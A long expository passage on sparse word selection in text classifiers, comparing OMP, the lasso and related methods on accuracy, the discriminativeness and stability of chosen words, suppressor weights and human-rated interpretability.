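Earlier exact methods for logistic regression could handle a few hundred features. Dedieu and colleagues handled about 50,000 within minutes, which is more than the vocabulary of any of the ten tasks. Their method treats only some of the decisions to keep or drop a feature as strictly yes or no, and adds more as needed. However, it requires a small training set, and it can slow down when the best model has many nonzero weights, as a text model with several hundred words might.

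Their faster method handles about a million features but doesn't guarantee the best list. It adjusts one weight at a time, then looks for small sets of features to swap in or out. The swaps address OMP's problem with "space", which stayed on the list after better words had made it unnecessary. On synthetic and real datasets with around 100,000 features, their algorithms predicted better and chose better features than leading lasso and greedy methods.

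For text, there is less reason to expect a large gain from a more thorough search. In the film-review comparison by Askari and colleagues, the best methods were about equally accurate with word lists of the same length, so such a search probably won't find a much shorter list that is just as accurate.

### The shape of the accuracy curve

A simple model shows why accuracy rises steeply at first and then levels off. Suppose every listed word occurs in 2% of documents, independently of the others, and always identifies the class correctly. On documents that contain none of the words, the classifier guesses and is right half the time.

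| Words on the list | Documents containing none of them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 67% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 13% | 93% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 99.9% |

Going from 20 words to 100 raises accuracy by 27 points, while the next 200 words add fewer than seven. Real words are less reliable and overlap more, so real accuracy levels off below 100%. It can also fall as the list grows, because later words are increasingly likely to reflect chance patterns in the training set.

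Scores usually peak with a list of between several hundred and 2,000 words. Forman found the peak at 500 to 1,000, with a decline beginning around 2,000, and reports that Yang and Pedersen's best scores also peaked below 2,000. Three of the older methods that Joachims tested on Reuters did best at 1,000 words, though the nearest alternatives he tried were 500 and 2,000. OMP's accuracy on the newsgroups levelled off at a similar length.

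A list of 50 words, which someone could read in under a minute, is therefore about 10 to 40 times shorter than the most accurate one. Accuracy can fall much less than that ratio suggests, because it stays nearly constant for list lengths around the best one. On the religion posts, Yogatama and Smith's lasso with about 70 words came within two points of ridge with the full vocabulary. On the congressional votes, the later lasso with about 20 words was four points behind OMP with 1,000.

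For a readable list, it is therefore better to set an acceptable loss of accuracy and take the shortest list within that limit than to take the highest-scoring list. A common rule allows a loss of one standard error on the development documents. On the computer posts, that is about two percentage points, so lists of very different lengths are acceptable.

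## Are the chosen words more telling?

A word list can be short and accurate and still reveal little about the classes. Skianis and colleagues cite "more discriminative features" as an advantage of OMP over the lasso. They don't define "discriminative", which could mean at least four things: that a word is strongly associated with one class, that it has a large weight, that removing it has a large effect on accuracy, or that people recognise it as relevant.

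The first three already differ on the eight documents about space and medicine. The last column of the table gives the rise in squared error when a word is removed and OMP can use only the other three.

| Word | Association (starting score) | Weight in OMP | Rise in error without the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| space | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| orbit | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| doctor | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| launch | 1 | 1 | 1 |

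"Space" has the strongest association, but removing it does no more harm than removing "launch", because "orbit" can replace it in two of its three documents. Removing "doctor" does the most harm, since no other word occurs in documents 5 and 6. "Orbit" has no weight and removing it does no harm to the OMP model, though people would recognise the word as relevant.

### Rare words and common words

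Even when words are chosen by association alone, different formulas can produce very different lists. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) tried a series of formulas on US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000 to find the words that best separated Democrats from Republicans.

They first scored each word by subtracting its share of one party's words from its share of the other's. This put "to", "my", "and" and "for" among the top Democratic words, and "the", "of" and "not" among the top Republican ones. Ratios had the opposite problem, with the most extreme values going to obscure words such as "bankruptcy" and "Chinese". The odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, which is informative, but the odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high.

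Neither formula accounts for chance. Because "the" is so common, small random variations in its use can produce a large difference in counts, and a word that occurs only a dozen times can easily have a lopsided ratio. Monroe and colleagues therefore divide the logarithm of the odds ratio by its standard error, which is roughly √(1/*a* + 1/*b*) for a word that one party uses *a* times and the other *b* times. Here are three invented examples, assuming that both parties speak the same total number of words.

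| Word | Uses by party A | Uses by party B | Difference | Ratio | Log ratio ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a rare word | 11 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 2.3 |
| a topical word | 300 | 100 | 200 | 3 | 9.5 |
| "the" | 10,100 | 9,900 | 200 | 1.02 | 1.4 |

Ranking by the difference doesn't separate the topical word from "the", and ranking by the ratio puts the rare word first. Only the measure in the last column ranks the topical word clearly first.

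Many people instead delete common function words, known as stop words, or drop words below a minimum count. Monroe and colleagues object that a stop list would delete "her", which has obvious political content in a debate about abortion, and would keep "Senate", which is merely frequent. A minimum count fills the top of the list with words that appear slightly more often than that.

Some function words still ranked high after Monroe and colleagues divided each word's score by its standard error. To remove them, they added imaginary counts to each party's speech, in proportion to how often senators used each word on all topics. This raised the amount of evidence required to move a word's estimated frequency away from its usual level, and raised it more for common words. "The", "you", "not", "of" and "be" dropped out of the top twenty Republican words, and "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain"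 and "necessary" came in.

A version of the lasso penalty set most party differences to exactly zero. The remaining differences were mainly in a few words: "kill", "baby", "procedure", "child", "mother" and "abort" for Republicans, and "women", "woman", "decision", "family", "friend" and "right" for Democrats. The same method found almost no differences in speeches congratulating sports teams, where we wouldn't expect the parties to differ.

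This list contains both "woman" and "women", one of which a sparse classifier might well drop as redundant. A classifier predicts the party from the words, so a second word has to add information that the first lacks. Monroe and colleagues instead predict the words from the party, because they think party plausibly influences word choice and not the other way round. In their model, "women" can stay on the list even if "woman" carries the same information. This is useful for someone who wants to know how the parties talk, but the list would misrepresent a classifier that uses only one of the two words.

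### Five words from each method

The evidence that OMP finds more discriminative words than the lasso is a table with ten entries. In it, Skianis and colleagues list the five words with the largest positive weights in each model for the medicine and space posts.

| Method | Words |
|---|---|
| Lasso | orbit, space, contribute, funding, landing |
| OMP | space, orbit, moon, planets, scientifically |

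The paper reports neither a measure of how well these words separate the classes nor any human ratings of them. "Space" and "orbit" are on both lists, so the lists differ by only three words each. Most people would probably prefer "moon" and "planets" to "contribute" and "funding". But "landing" is a good space word, and "scientifically" could come from either group.

The lists also show only a small part of each model. The lasso kept about 260 words on this task and OMP about 700, and the table leaves out every word that counts towards medicine. "Moon" and "planets" may also be in the lasso model, with smaller weights. The lasso shrinks the weights of rare words most, so a reliable but rare word can rank low. In OMP, a word like "scientifically" could get a large weight by correcting errors on a few posts.

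OMP was also more accurate on these posts, but accuracy measures the whole model and doesn't make its top five words better. An easy and fair test would be to count how many test posts from each group contain each word, and to ask people who don't know which method chose a word which group it suggests. The evidence for the claim is close to anecdotal because it covers only one task and five words a side.

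### Thirty-six students rate the lists

The lasso has had a proper test with human raters, but OMP has not. Jia, Miratrix and colleagues (2014), in *Concise Comparative Summaries (CCS) of Large Text Corpora with a Human Experiment*, used sparse classifiers to summarise how the *New York Times* covered a country. For example, they labelled an article as about China if it mentioned the country often enough. They then removed the words that determined the label and trained a classifier to predict it from the remaining words and phrases. The phrases the classifier kept became the summary.

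Jia and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the phrases:

- Co-occurrence takes the phrases with the highest average value in the articles about the country.
- Correlation takes those with the strongest correlation with the label, scoring each one separately.
- The lasso here means linear regression with the lasso penalty.
- Sparse logistic regression has the same penalty but uses log loss, like the lasso models of Skianis and colleagues.

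Their sample lists for China in 2009 show typical faults of the first two methods. Nine of the 15 co-occurrence entries are function words such as "and", "by" and "the". The correlation list has five variations on one name: "beijing and", "beijings", "from beijing", "in beijing" and "the beijing". The two sparse methods list "beijing" once, which leaves room for "uighurs", "hong kong" and "north korea". Their lists share 11 phrases.

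The team combined the four selectors with three other choices. The text units were either whole articles or single paragraphs. Five labelling rules set how many mentions of a country were enough. The team prepared the counts by removing stop words, rescaling each phrase's column of counts to length 1, or applying tf–idf. Leaving out two of the labelling rules for paragraphs gave 96 summarisers. Each produced one list for each of 15 countries, for a total of 1,440 lists.

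The raters were 36 undergraduates, who each completed six blocks, each about one randomly chosen country. In each block, the student read the first 120 words of four articles and rated their relevance to the country, then rated four randomly chosen lists. Jia and colleagues averaged the scores for content, relevance and redundancy into one measure of quality. This gives at most 864 list ratings, or about nine per summariser, so the experiment can compare types of method much better than individual combinations.

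The table shows which differences between selectors were statistically significant.

| Preparation of the counts | Whole articles | Single paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | Both sparse methods beat correlation and co-occurrence | All others beat co-occurrence |
| Stop words removed | All others beat co-occurrence, and the lasso beats correlation | Both sparse methods beat co-occurrence |
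| Columns rescaled to length 1 | Both sparse methods beat co-occurrence, and the lasso beats correlation | None |
| tf–idf | None | None |

On whole articles, the sparse methods produced better lists overall, but with tf–idf the advantage disappeared. Co-occurrence and sparse logistic regression may even have been slightly ahead of the lasso there. A method that just picks the heaviest phrases can thus compete with a sparse classifier if the counts are prepared well. (With fewer ratings in each row, a small difference could also have gone undetected.)

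When the documents were paragraphs instead of articles, correlation did as well as the sparse methods, and the best preparation changed too. For articles, tf–idf was best, followed by rescaling and then stop-word removal. For paragraphs, rescaling was best and tf–idf did no better than removing stop words. Jia and colleagues traced this to how tf–idf treats common words. It multiplies a word's count by the logarithm of a ratio, the total number of documents over the number that contain the word. If "with" occurs in 95% of articles, the factor is about 0.05, and hardly any method will select it. If it occurs in only 30% of paragraphs, the factor is 1.2, which is no longer small. Rescaling uses the counts over the whole collection, so it depends much less on where one document ends and the next begins.

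The lasso was the most consistent selector. Its ratings didn't differ significantly between the three preparations for either articles or paragraphs, and Jia and colleagues recommend it for that reason. They describe sparse logistic regression as more sensitive to the preparation, and on paragraphs it did significantly worse with tf–idf than with rescaling. It also took about 105 seconds per list, compared with nine for the lasso.

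This gives only limited support to the lasso models in the ten-task comparison, because they use log loss and so resemble the more sensitive method. They also take plain word frequencies as input. None of the 96 summarisers combined raw counts with a vocabulary that still included stop words, so the lasso's consistency might not extend to that combination.

The experiment also doesn't show whether OMP chooses better words than the lasso. Jia and colleagues explain the lasso as a repeated search for the phrase with the highest correlation, with the labels adjusted after each choice to remove that phrase's influence. OMP works in much the same way, so it should also avoid filling a list with variations on "beijing". That is a reason to expect OMP to choose better words than correlation does, but not better words than the lasso does.

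*Convex Approaches to Text Summarization* (Gawalt, 2012) describes an earlier, smaller test with five selectors and five volunteers. The volunteers favoured sparse logistic regression. Gawalt also measured how well each selector's words predicted the labels, and bi-normal separation, the score that did best in Forman's tests, was among the worst. Gawalt's and Jia's experiments aren't independent, because Gawalt was one of Jia's co-authors.

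### Lists made to be short

Jia and colleagues chose the length of their lists for ease of reading rather than accuracy. They usually tuned the penalty to give 15 phrases, few enough for a researcher to read quickly and to compare several lists. They accept that such a model underfits. They also write that there is "no reasonable expectation" that the true model is sparse, since many phrases should be at least somewhat relevant to a country.

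A phrase's absence from a sparse classifier's list is weak evidence that it is irrelevant. For example, "exports" is on the lasso's list for China but missing from the list that sparse logistic regression produced from the same articles.

Short lists can also include words by chance. In a case study of Egypt, the list for the weeks before the Arab Spring included "cats" and "milan". Only 62 articles from that period mentioned Egypt, and these rare words happened to appear in them unusually often.

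### Phrases instead of words

Some of the words on such lists are hard to interpret because they appear without their context. Miratrix and Ackerman (2016), in *Conducting sparse feature selection on arbitrarily long phrases in text corpora*, let a sparse classifier choose phrases of any length. There are far too many possible phrases to list in advance, so the method builds them as it goes. A phrase can't occur more often than the shorter phrase it begins with, which limits how useful any longer version could be. If that limit is below the best score so far, the method skips all the longer versions.

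Miratrix and Ackerman applied this to 49,558 official US reports on deaths and serious accidents at work. Seventeen of the reports concerned methylene chloride, a toxic solvent. The eight phrases listed for these included "a bathtub", "paint stripper", "stripper contained" and "and reglazing". They point to a real pattern, since at least 14 workers had died since 2000 in connection with refinishing bathtubs. The word "contained" would mean nothing alone, but "stripper contained" suggests where the solvent was. Still, six of the 17 reports contained none of the eight phrases.

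A stricter penalty shortened that list to "a bathtub" and "stripper contained". Miratrix and Ackerman set this penalty by shuffling the labels and finding how strong it had to be to leave an empty list. If the real labels still produce a list at that strength, the reports and the labels are probably related. The test covers only the list as a whole, so any single phrase could still be there by chance. The two-phrase list is also less informative than the longer one.

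Their experiments with rescaling show how much control a researcher has over the kind of phrase that appears. They divide each phrase's counts by

(sum of counts^q)^(1/q)

With q = 2, this is the usual rescaling to length 1. Suppose one phrase occurs once in each of four reports and another once in each of 400. The rescaling then divides the more common phrase's counts by a number 46 times as large as the rarer phrase's if q is 1.2, ten times as large if q is 2, and about three times as large if q is 4. A higher q therefore favours common phrases. The table gives averages over lists for 100 topics.

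| q | Phrases on the list | Words per phrase | Median occurrences of a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8 | 2.9 | 110 |
| 2 | 24 | 2.2 | 435 |
| 4 | 35 | 1.8 | 1,761 |

For carbon monoxide, a low q selected "their blood", which occurs in five reports on chemical accidents, all about carbon monoxide. A high q selected "employees", which occurs in 126 of the 243 carbon monoxide reports but also in more than 1,200 reports on other chemicals. The plural "employees" is probably a clue because a gas tends to poison several people at once. "Their blood" is more reliable, but "employees" covers far more cases, so either could count as more discriminative.

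Accuracy doesn't settle which list is better, because two classifiers can perform about equally well with lists of equal length, one made up of general terms and the other of specific ones. Miratrix and Ackerman also ran an older phrase method without any rescaling. Its lists averaged 25 phrases, as did those from their own method with q = 2, and the F-measures were close, at 0.25 for the older method and 0.23 for theirs. But the older method's phrases had a median of about 10,000 occurrences, compared with about 370 for theirs.

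No one rated these lists, so the case for phrases rests on examples. Miratrix and Ackerman suggest a good test, in which people try to pick out the real list from among lists made from shuffled labels.

### What a good summary leaves out

For carbon monoxide, the first lists were full of words such as "carbon", "monoxide", "poisoning" and "carboxyhemoglobin", which didn't show how the accidents happened. Miratrix and Ackerman repeatedly banned such words by hand and retrained the model. The final lists reflected known patterns in how the poisonings happen, such as the use of propane-powered forklifts in cold storage rooms. Miratrix and Ackerman saw no way to automate the banning, because the banned words were excellent predictors. By three of the four meanings, these words were among the most discriminative in the collection, and people would have called them relevant too.

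Banning them is sensible if the aim is to learn about accidents, but someone who wants to know how a classifier recognises carbon monoxide reports needs "monoxide" on the list, however obvious it is. The same goes for "contributed research", a phrase that all four selectors of Jia and colleagues chose for China. It probably comes from the credits at the end of articles. It would be clutter in a summary of the news, but it belongs in a description of the classifier, which may be recognising how the newspaper credits its staff in China as well as what it reports.

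The students rated the lists as summaries by comparing them with articles. They never saw what a classifier did with an article, so a high rating means only that a list seemed relevant and not too repetitive. Even if a classifier relied on "contributed research" for half its decisions, a list without that phrase might well have earned a better score.

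## Can the chosen words and their weights be taken at face value?

The chosen words and their weights cannot safely be taken at face value, even if the classifier is accurate. Slightly different training documents can produce a different list, so words on it such as "space", "doctor" and "launch" do not necessarily separate the classes better than any others. A word can also get a large weight even though it is equally common in both classes, so its weight may not measure how strongly it points to a class.

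### One document fewer

In the eight-document example, "space" occurs in documents 1, 2 and 3, and "orbit" in documents 1 and 2. Without document 3, the two words occur in exactly the same documents, so nothing in the training data distinguishes them. The methods then give these weights:

| Method | space | orbit | doctor | launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMP, vocabulary in alphabetical order | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
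| OMP, vocabulary in reverse order | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Lasso, λ = 1 | any part of 0.5 | the rest of 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Ridge, half the sum of squared weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.67 | 0.5 |

OMP picks whichever of the two words comes first in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary is in alphabetical order, removing one document changes the chosen word from "space" to "orbit". The lasso has infinitely many solutions, because every way of dividing a total weight of 0.5 between the two words gives the same loss and penalty, and the solution a user sees depends on the software.

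The two OMP models make identical predictions on all seven training documents but can make different predictions on new ones. If a document contains "orbit" and none of the other words, one model puts it in the space class and the other leaves it tied.

Ridge gives "space" and "orbit" equal weights, but its weights can also be misleading. Those two words and "doctor" each occur in two documents of a single class, so all three are equally good evidence. "Doctor" gets the largest weight only because no other word duplicates it.

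### When a method finds the right words

Suppose that a short list of words really did determine the labels. Whether OMP or the lasso finds that list depends on how well the true words can imitate the others. Take any word outside the true list and approximate its column of counts as closely as possible with the columns of the k true words:

x ≈ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₖxₖ

Tropp proved that OMP finds the true words if, for every word outside the list,

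|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₖ| < 1

This result assumes that all columns have length 1 and that the true words fit the labels exactly. The same condition is sufficient for basis pursuit, a relative of the lasso that finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

The condition fails in the earlier variant of the example, where "launch" also occurs in document 3 and the best list is "orbit", "launch" and "doctor". The closest approximation to "space" uses 0.82 of "orbit" and 0.41 of "launch", for a total of 1.22, and OMP does choose "space" first. General words are a risk because a word that occurs alongside several more specific ones can correlate with the labels better than any one of them.

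For the lasso, Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, derived a similar condition that allows for noise:

|s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₖaₖ| < 1

Each s is +1 or −1, the sign of that word's true weight. Zhao and Yu call this the irrepresentable condition. If it holds by some margin, the probability that the lasso finds the true features with the right signs approaches 1 as the data grow. If the sum exceeds 1 for at least one irrelevant feature, no amount of data or choice of penalty can guarantee the right list of features.

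Zhao and Yu show this with 1,000 simulated observations and three features. Only the first two affect the outcome, but the third is two-thirds of the first plus two-thirds of the second plus a little noise. When the true weights are 2 and 3, their signs match, so the two-thirds add up to 4/3, and the lasso picks the irrelevant third feature first and never drops it. When the true weights are −2 and 3, their signs differ, so the two-thirds cancel and the lasso can find the right pair. They attribute the failure to shrinkage. The lasso estimates weights for the relevant features that are too small, and a correlated but irrelevant feature makes up the difference.

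Nobody knows the true list in advance, so both papers also give a rule that uses only μ, the largest correlation between any two columns. (For Tropp, this is the sum of the products of their entries after scaling to length 1.) The true list is safe if

μ < 1 / (2k − 1)

The guarantee therefore covers a list of ten words only if μ is below 0.053, and a list of 300 words only if μ is below 0.0017. Two words that each occur in ten documents, and occur together in only one of them, have a μ of 0.1 on Tropp's scale. Pairs of words with identical counts in every document are common in text, and they have a μ of 1, which rules out a guarantee even for a list of one word.

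A list can still be correct when this rule is broken, because the rule assumes the worst arrangement of correlations. Zhao and Yu therefore tested the irrepresentable condition itself on randomly generated correlations. It held in 83% of cases when 4 of 32 features were relevant, in 19.5% when 32 of 256 were, and in none of 1,000 when 64 of 256 were. Word counts are correlated differently, so these percentages don't apply to text, but they suggest that the true list is much harder to recover when it is longer.

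### Measuring how much a list changes

In practice, researchers measure stability by training on many random samples of the same documents and comparing the resulting lists. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, found 15 different measures in the literature and showed that each lacked at least one property they considered desirable. Their own index is

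stability = 1 − V / [(k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d)]

Here d is the size of the vocabulary and k̄ is the average length of the lists. V is the average, over all words, of p(1 − p) × M/(M − 1), where p is the share of the M lists that include the word. The index is 1 if all the lists are identical and averages 0 if they are random. Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale from research on agreement between human raters, where values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent.

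The denominator corrects for overlap expected by chance. The two OMP lists above share two of their three words, but any two three-word lists from a four-word vocabulary must share at least two. Their stability is therefore −0.33, the lowest possible value for two such lists. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the same overlap would give a stability of 0.67.

Kalousis, Prados and Hilario (2006), in *Stability of feature selection algorithms*, made some of the few published measurements on text. Their five collections contained sentences labelled by relevance to a topic in protein research, with vocabularies of 2,112 to 4,031 words. They compared the top ten words from training sets that shared roughly 78% of their sentences. Information gain, which scores each word separately, gave lists that shared about nine words on average. Lists of the words with the largest weights in a linear support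 vector machine shared about seven, and only about five on one collection.

Information gain is more stable partly because it doesn't remove redundant words. If "space" and "orbit" have identical counts, they get identical scores, and choosing one doesn't exclude the other. The drawback is that the list contains more near-duplicates.

Kalousis and colleagues didn't test the lasso or OMP. Both would probably be less stable than information gain, since each tends to leave out a word once a similar one is in the model. The lists in the ten-task comparison may be even less stable, because those tasks had about 1,000 training documents and many more words than documents. The protein collections had 3,237 to 7,977 sentences each, and more sentences than words. *Robustness and Predictive Performance of Homogeneous Ensemble Feature Selection in Text Classification* notes that there has been little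 work on stability in text classification compared with research on genes.

Accuracy is a poor guide to stability. Nogueira and colleagues simulated 100 features, 50 of them relevant and strongly correlated with one another, and trained an elastic net on repeated samples. One setting gave a stability of 0.34 and another gave 0.98, but both misclassified 14% of cases. The more stable setting selected all 50 relevant features in every sample. The lasso, trained on the same kind of data, left out 39 of the 50 even when tuned for stability as well as fit.

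### Keeping the words that win most votes

Combining many runs can make an unstable method useful. In *Stability Selection* (2008), Meinshausen and Bühlmann run a selection method, such as the lasso or OMP, on many random halves of the training data and keep the features that it selects in a large enough share of them. They suggest using 100 halves and setting the threshold for that share between 60% and 90%, according to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), which repeats this advice for boosting.

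Running OMP with a budget of three words on every possible half of the example documents, with ties broken at random, gives these shares:

| Word | All eight documents | Without document 3 |
|---|---|---|
| space | 71% | 36% |
| orbit | 21% | 36% |
| doctor | 79% | 71% |
| launch | 50% | 43% |
| at least one of "space" and "orbit" | 93% | 71% |

With a threshold of 60%, stability selection keeps "space" and "doctor" from the full set. Without document 3, it keeps only "doctor", because the selections are divided between "space" and "orbit" and neither word meets the threshold. This drops all the evidence for the space class, although the model includes at least one of the two words as often as it includes "doctor". Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that a user can instead count how often at least one of a set of related features is selected, as in the last row, but the user has to know which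 words are related.

The method also limits the expected number of irrelevant features that it keeps, which is at most

q² / [(2π − 1) × d]

where π is the threshold, d is again the size of the vocabulary, and q is the average number of features selected from each half. With a threshold of 90% and the 25,787 words of the medicine and space posts, the limit is about 0.5 words if each half selects 100, but about 24 if each half selects 700.

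This limit depends on the assumption that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is perhaps stronger than one would wish, and it is especially doubtful for text, where a common word has many more chances to be selected than a rare one. Which words count as irrelevant is also unclear, since most words have some slight connection to a topic. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids that problem by limiting how many features are kept despite a low probability of selection, so no feature has to be classified as "signal" or "noise".

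Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested their method on the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of bacteria. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, so only those six could be relevant. A lasso tuned for prediction included 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly. When the method also varied each gene's penalty at random, all six ranked above every shuffled gene. They proved that this randomised version can find the true features even where the irrepresentable condition fails.

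There is less evidence on text. Nogueira and colleagues found that stability selection was on average more stable than the lasso on all four of their datasets. One of these was Spambase, a collection of emails described mostly by word frequencies, but it has only 57 features, so it is a much easier case than a full vocabulary.

### A weight depends on the other words

Even a perfectly stable list needs careful reading. A weight measures how much the score changes when a word's count rises by one and the counts of all the other words in the model stay the same, not how strongly the word on its own is connected to the class. Adding or dropping a word can therefore change the weights of the rest.

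Suppose some people who post about space or medicine work at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and sign their posts with its name. A classifier learns from eight new invented posts, using only the words "space" and "goddard".

| Posts | Count of "space" | Count of "goddard" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 space posts, unsigned | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 space posts, signed | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 medicine posts, unsigned | 0 | 0 | −1 |
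| 2 medicine posts, signed | 1 | 1 | −1 |

"Goddard" occurs in half the posts of each class, so on its own it is useless for telling them apart. "Space" is informative but unreliable, because a count of 1 can come from the topic or from the signature. Together, they predict every label exactly:

score = 2 × space − 2 × goddard − 1

The weight of −2 on "goddard" cancels the extra "space" in the signature, although it makes the word look like strong evidence for medicine. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Without "goddard", the weight of "space" falls from 2 to 1, and the four posts with a count of 1 all get a score of zero.

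The sign of a weight can also change depending on which other words are in the model. If three of the space posts and one of the medicine posts carried the signature, "goddard" alone would get a weight of +1, because it would be more common in space posts. With "space" also in the model, the weight of "goddard" would still be −2.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described this problem for brain recordings. A sensor that picks up only noise can get a large weight because it helps remove the same noise from another sensor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example with two features, one equal to signal plus disturbance and the other to the disturbance alone. Weights of 1 and −1 recover the signal exactly, so the two features look equally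 important.

Common tools for explaining predictions don't necessarily solve this. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that several return the weights when the model is linear. A more useful check is to predict the words from the class, as Monroe and colleagues did with political speeches. In the invented posts, "space" averages 1.5 occurrences per space post and 0.5 per medicine post, while "goddard" averages 0.5 in both. Printing these averages next to the weights would show that "goddard" isn't a medical word.

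Sparse methods can still select suppressors, but they do so less readily. OMP gives "goddard" a starting score of zero and selects it only after "space" has left errors that "goddard" can correct. The lasso with λ = 1 gives "space" a weight of 1 and "goddard" a weight of −0.5, and it leaves "goddard" out when λ is 4/3 or more. Because a suppressor is selected only if it corrects enough errors, a short list probably contains fewer suppressors than a dense model does. How common they are in real text classifiers is an open question.

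### What a missing word means

A word that is not on the list has no effect on the model's prediction, but it may still carry information about the class, as "orbit" does in the original example.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines one set of features that are statistically related to the target and another set that influence the model. "Space" belongs to both sets, "orbit" only to the first, and "goddard" only to the second. The paper warns that a clinician who sees that a patient's sex influences a model may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

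*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) defines a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target, which would make the weight on "goddard" a false positive. That definition suits someone studying how people write about space, but an explanation of what the classifier responds to should include "goddard", because the model can't classify half the posts without it.

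If no word on the list refers to gender, the model doesn't use such words directly, but that isn't enough to show that it is fair. Its scores could still differ between men and women, because other words on the list may be more common in one group's writing.

### Many lists, one accuracy

If each of 20 words on a list has one substitute that works equally well, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, equally accurate lists of the same length. Researchers sometimes call a collection of models with nearly the same accuracy a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

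Small test sets can't separate models whose accuracies differ by a point or two, so more models appear equally accurate. On the film reviews, for example, the lasso and OMP were equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either word list as an account of how people praise films. Kalousis and colleagues note that very different feature sets can produce the same pattern of predictions, especially when the features are redundant.

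Someone who wants to learn about language therefore needs more than one list. Stability selection gives the share of samples in which each word is selected, and a list could also show each word's closest substitutes. Listing "space (or orbit)" would be more accurate than listing either word alone, but it would make the list longer.

The list still accurately describes the classifier that produced it. If OMP happens to keep "orbit" instead of "space", that model uses "orbit" and ignores "space", even if many other models would have been as accurate. Someone who has to approve a particular classifier, or wants to challenge one of its decisions, needs to know only how that model works. A sparse list with its weights and bias fully describes this. Instability becomes a problem only when someone retrains the model and keeps using the old list.

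Readers can still misinterpret a correct weight. The word "goddard" has a weight of −2, but the signature it appears in also contains "space", which has a weight of +2, so signing a post leaves its score unchanged. Someone who sees the −2 might instead expect the classifier to push signed posts towards medicine. The −2 is the effect of adding "goddard" without the "space" that normally follows it, which almost never happens in these posts.

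## Do people understand a classifier better when it uses fewer words?

In experiments with apartment prices and photographs, people predicted a linear model's output more accurately when it used few features and they could see the weights. They didn't become better at deciding when to follow the model, and visible weights sometimes made them worse at noticing its mistakes. There is less evidence on text. People who saw the weights of a word-based classifier got much better at changing its decisions while the weights were on the screen, but no better at predicting those decisions. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to a sparse or a dense word model.

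### What counts as understanding

Researchers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that the word covers several distinct ideas, and separates three ways in which a model can be transparent:

- Simulatability means that a person can take in the whole model at once and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation behind a prediction.
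- Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency means that people understand how training behaves, for example because they can prove that it always reaches the same solution.

Simulatability fits the common claim that lasso models are easier to interpret than dense models trained on the same inputs. But Lipton points out that, by the same standard, a linear model with enough features may be less transparent than a compact neural network. What counts as a "reasonable" time is a matter of opinion, though human capacity is so limited that opinions can differ by only a few orders of magnitude. Nobody could take in a ridge model with 25,787 words at once, and even the 700 words that OMP kept on the same posts would be difficult.

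Sparsity does less for Lipton's other two kinds of transparency, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. Word counts are easy to explain as inputs, but Lipton warns that weights can be fragile. Vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The weight on "Goddard" had the same problem, which can occur even in a model with two words. Sparse methods can also reduce algorithmic transparency. When two words have identical counts, ridge still has a single best set of weights, but the choice of software can affect which word the lasso or OMP keeps.

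*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by the same three properties, calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept", and limits the depth of decision trees to make them simulatable. Any such limit is a guess about how deep a tree people can follow. It may be a good guess, but confirming it requires testing with people.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three levels of testing. In the most demanding, real users do their real work with the model's help, such as doctors making diagnoses. In the second, ordinary people do a simplified task. They might predict the model's output for a given input (forward simulation), say how the input would have to change to produce a different output (counterfactual simulation), or pick the better of two explanations. The students who rated word lists for Jia and colleagues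 did something close to the last of these tasks. The least demanding test involves no people and measures a proxy, such as the number of nonzero weights.

Doshi-Velez and Kim add that showing one model is sparser than another is good evidence of interpretability only if earlier experiments have justified sparsity as a proxy for it. The comparisons of the lasso, OMP and the group lasso on text count nonzero weights and print a few example words, so that justification would have to come from other people's experiments.

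*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no set protocol for measuring simulatability. In some experiments, participants can see the weights and only have to do the arithmetic. In others, they see the weights for a while and later have to predict from memory. A short list of words could help in the first case by reducing the arithmetic, and in the second by leaving less to remember.

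### What should the proxy count?

The number of nonzero weights matters most to someone who wants to learn the whole model, while the number of words active in a document matters most to someone checking one decision. Lipton similarly distinguishes between a model's size and the computation needed for one prediction. A dense model needs about 159 multiplications and 159 additions, counting the bias, to score the average post in the newsgroup sample. A sparse model with two words active in the post needs two multiplications and two additions.

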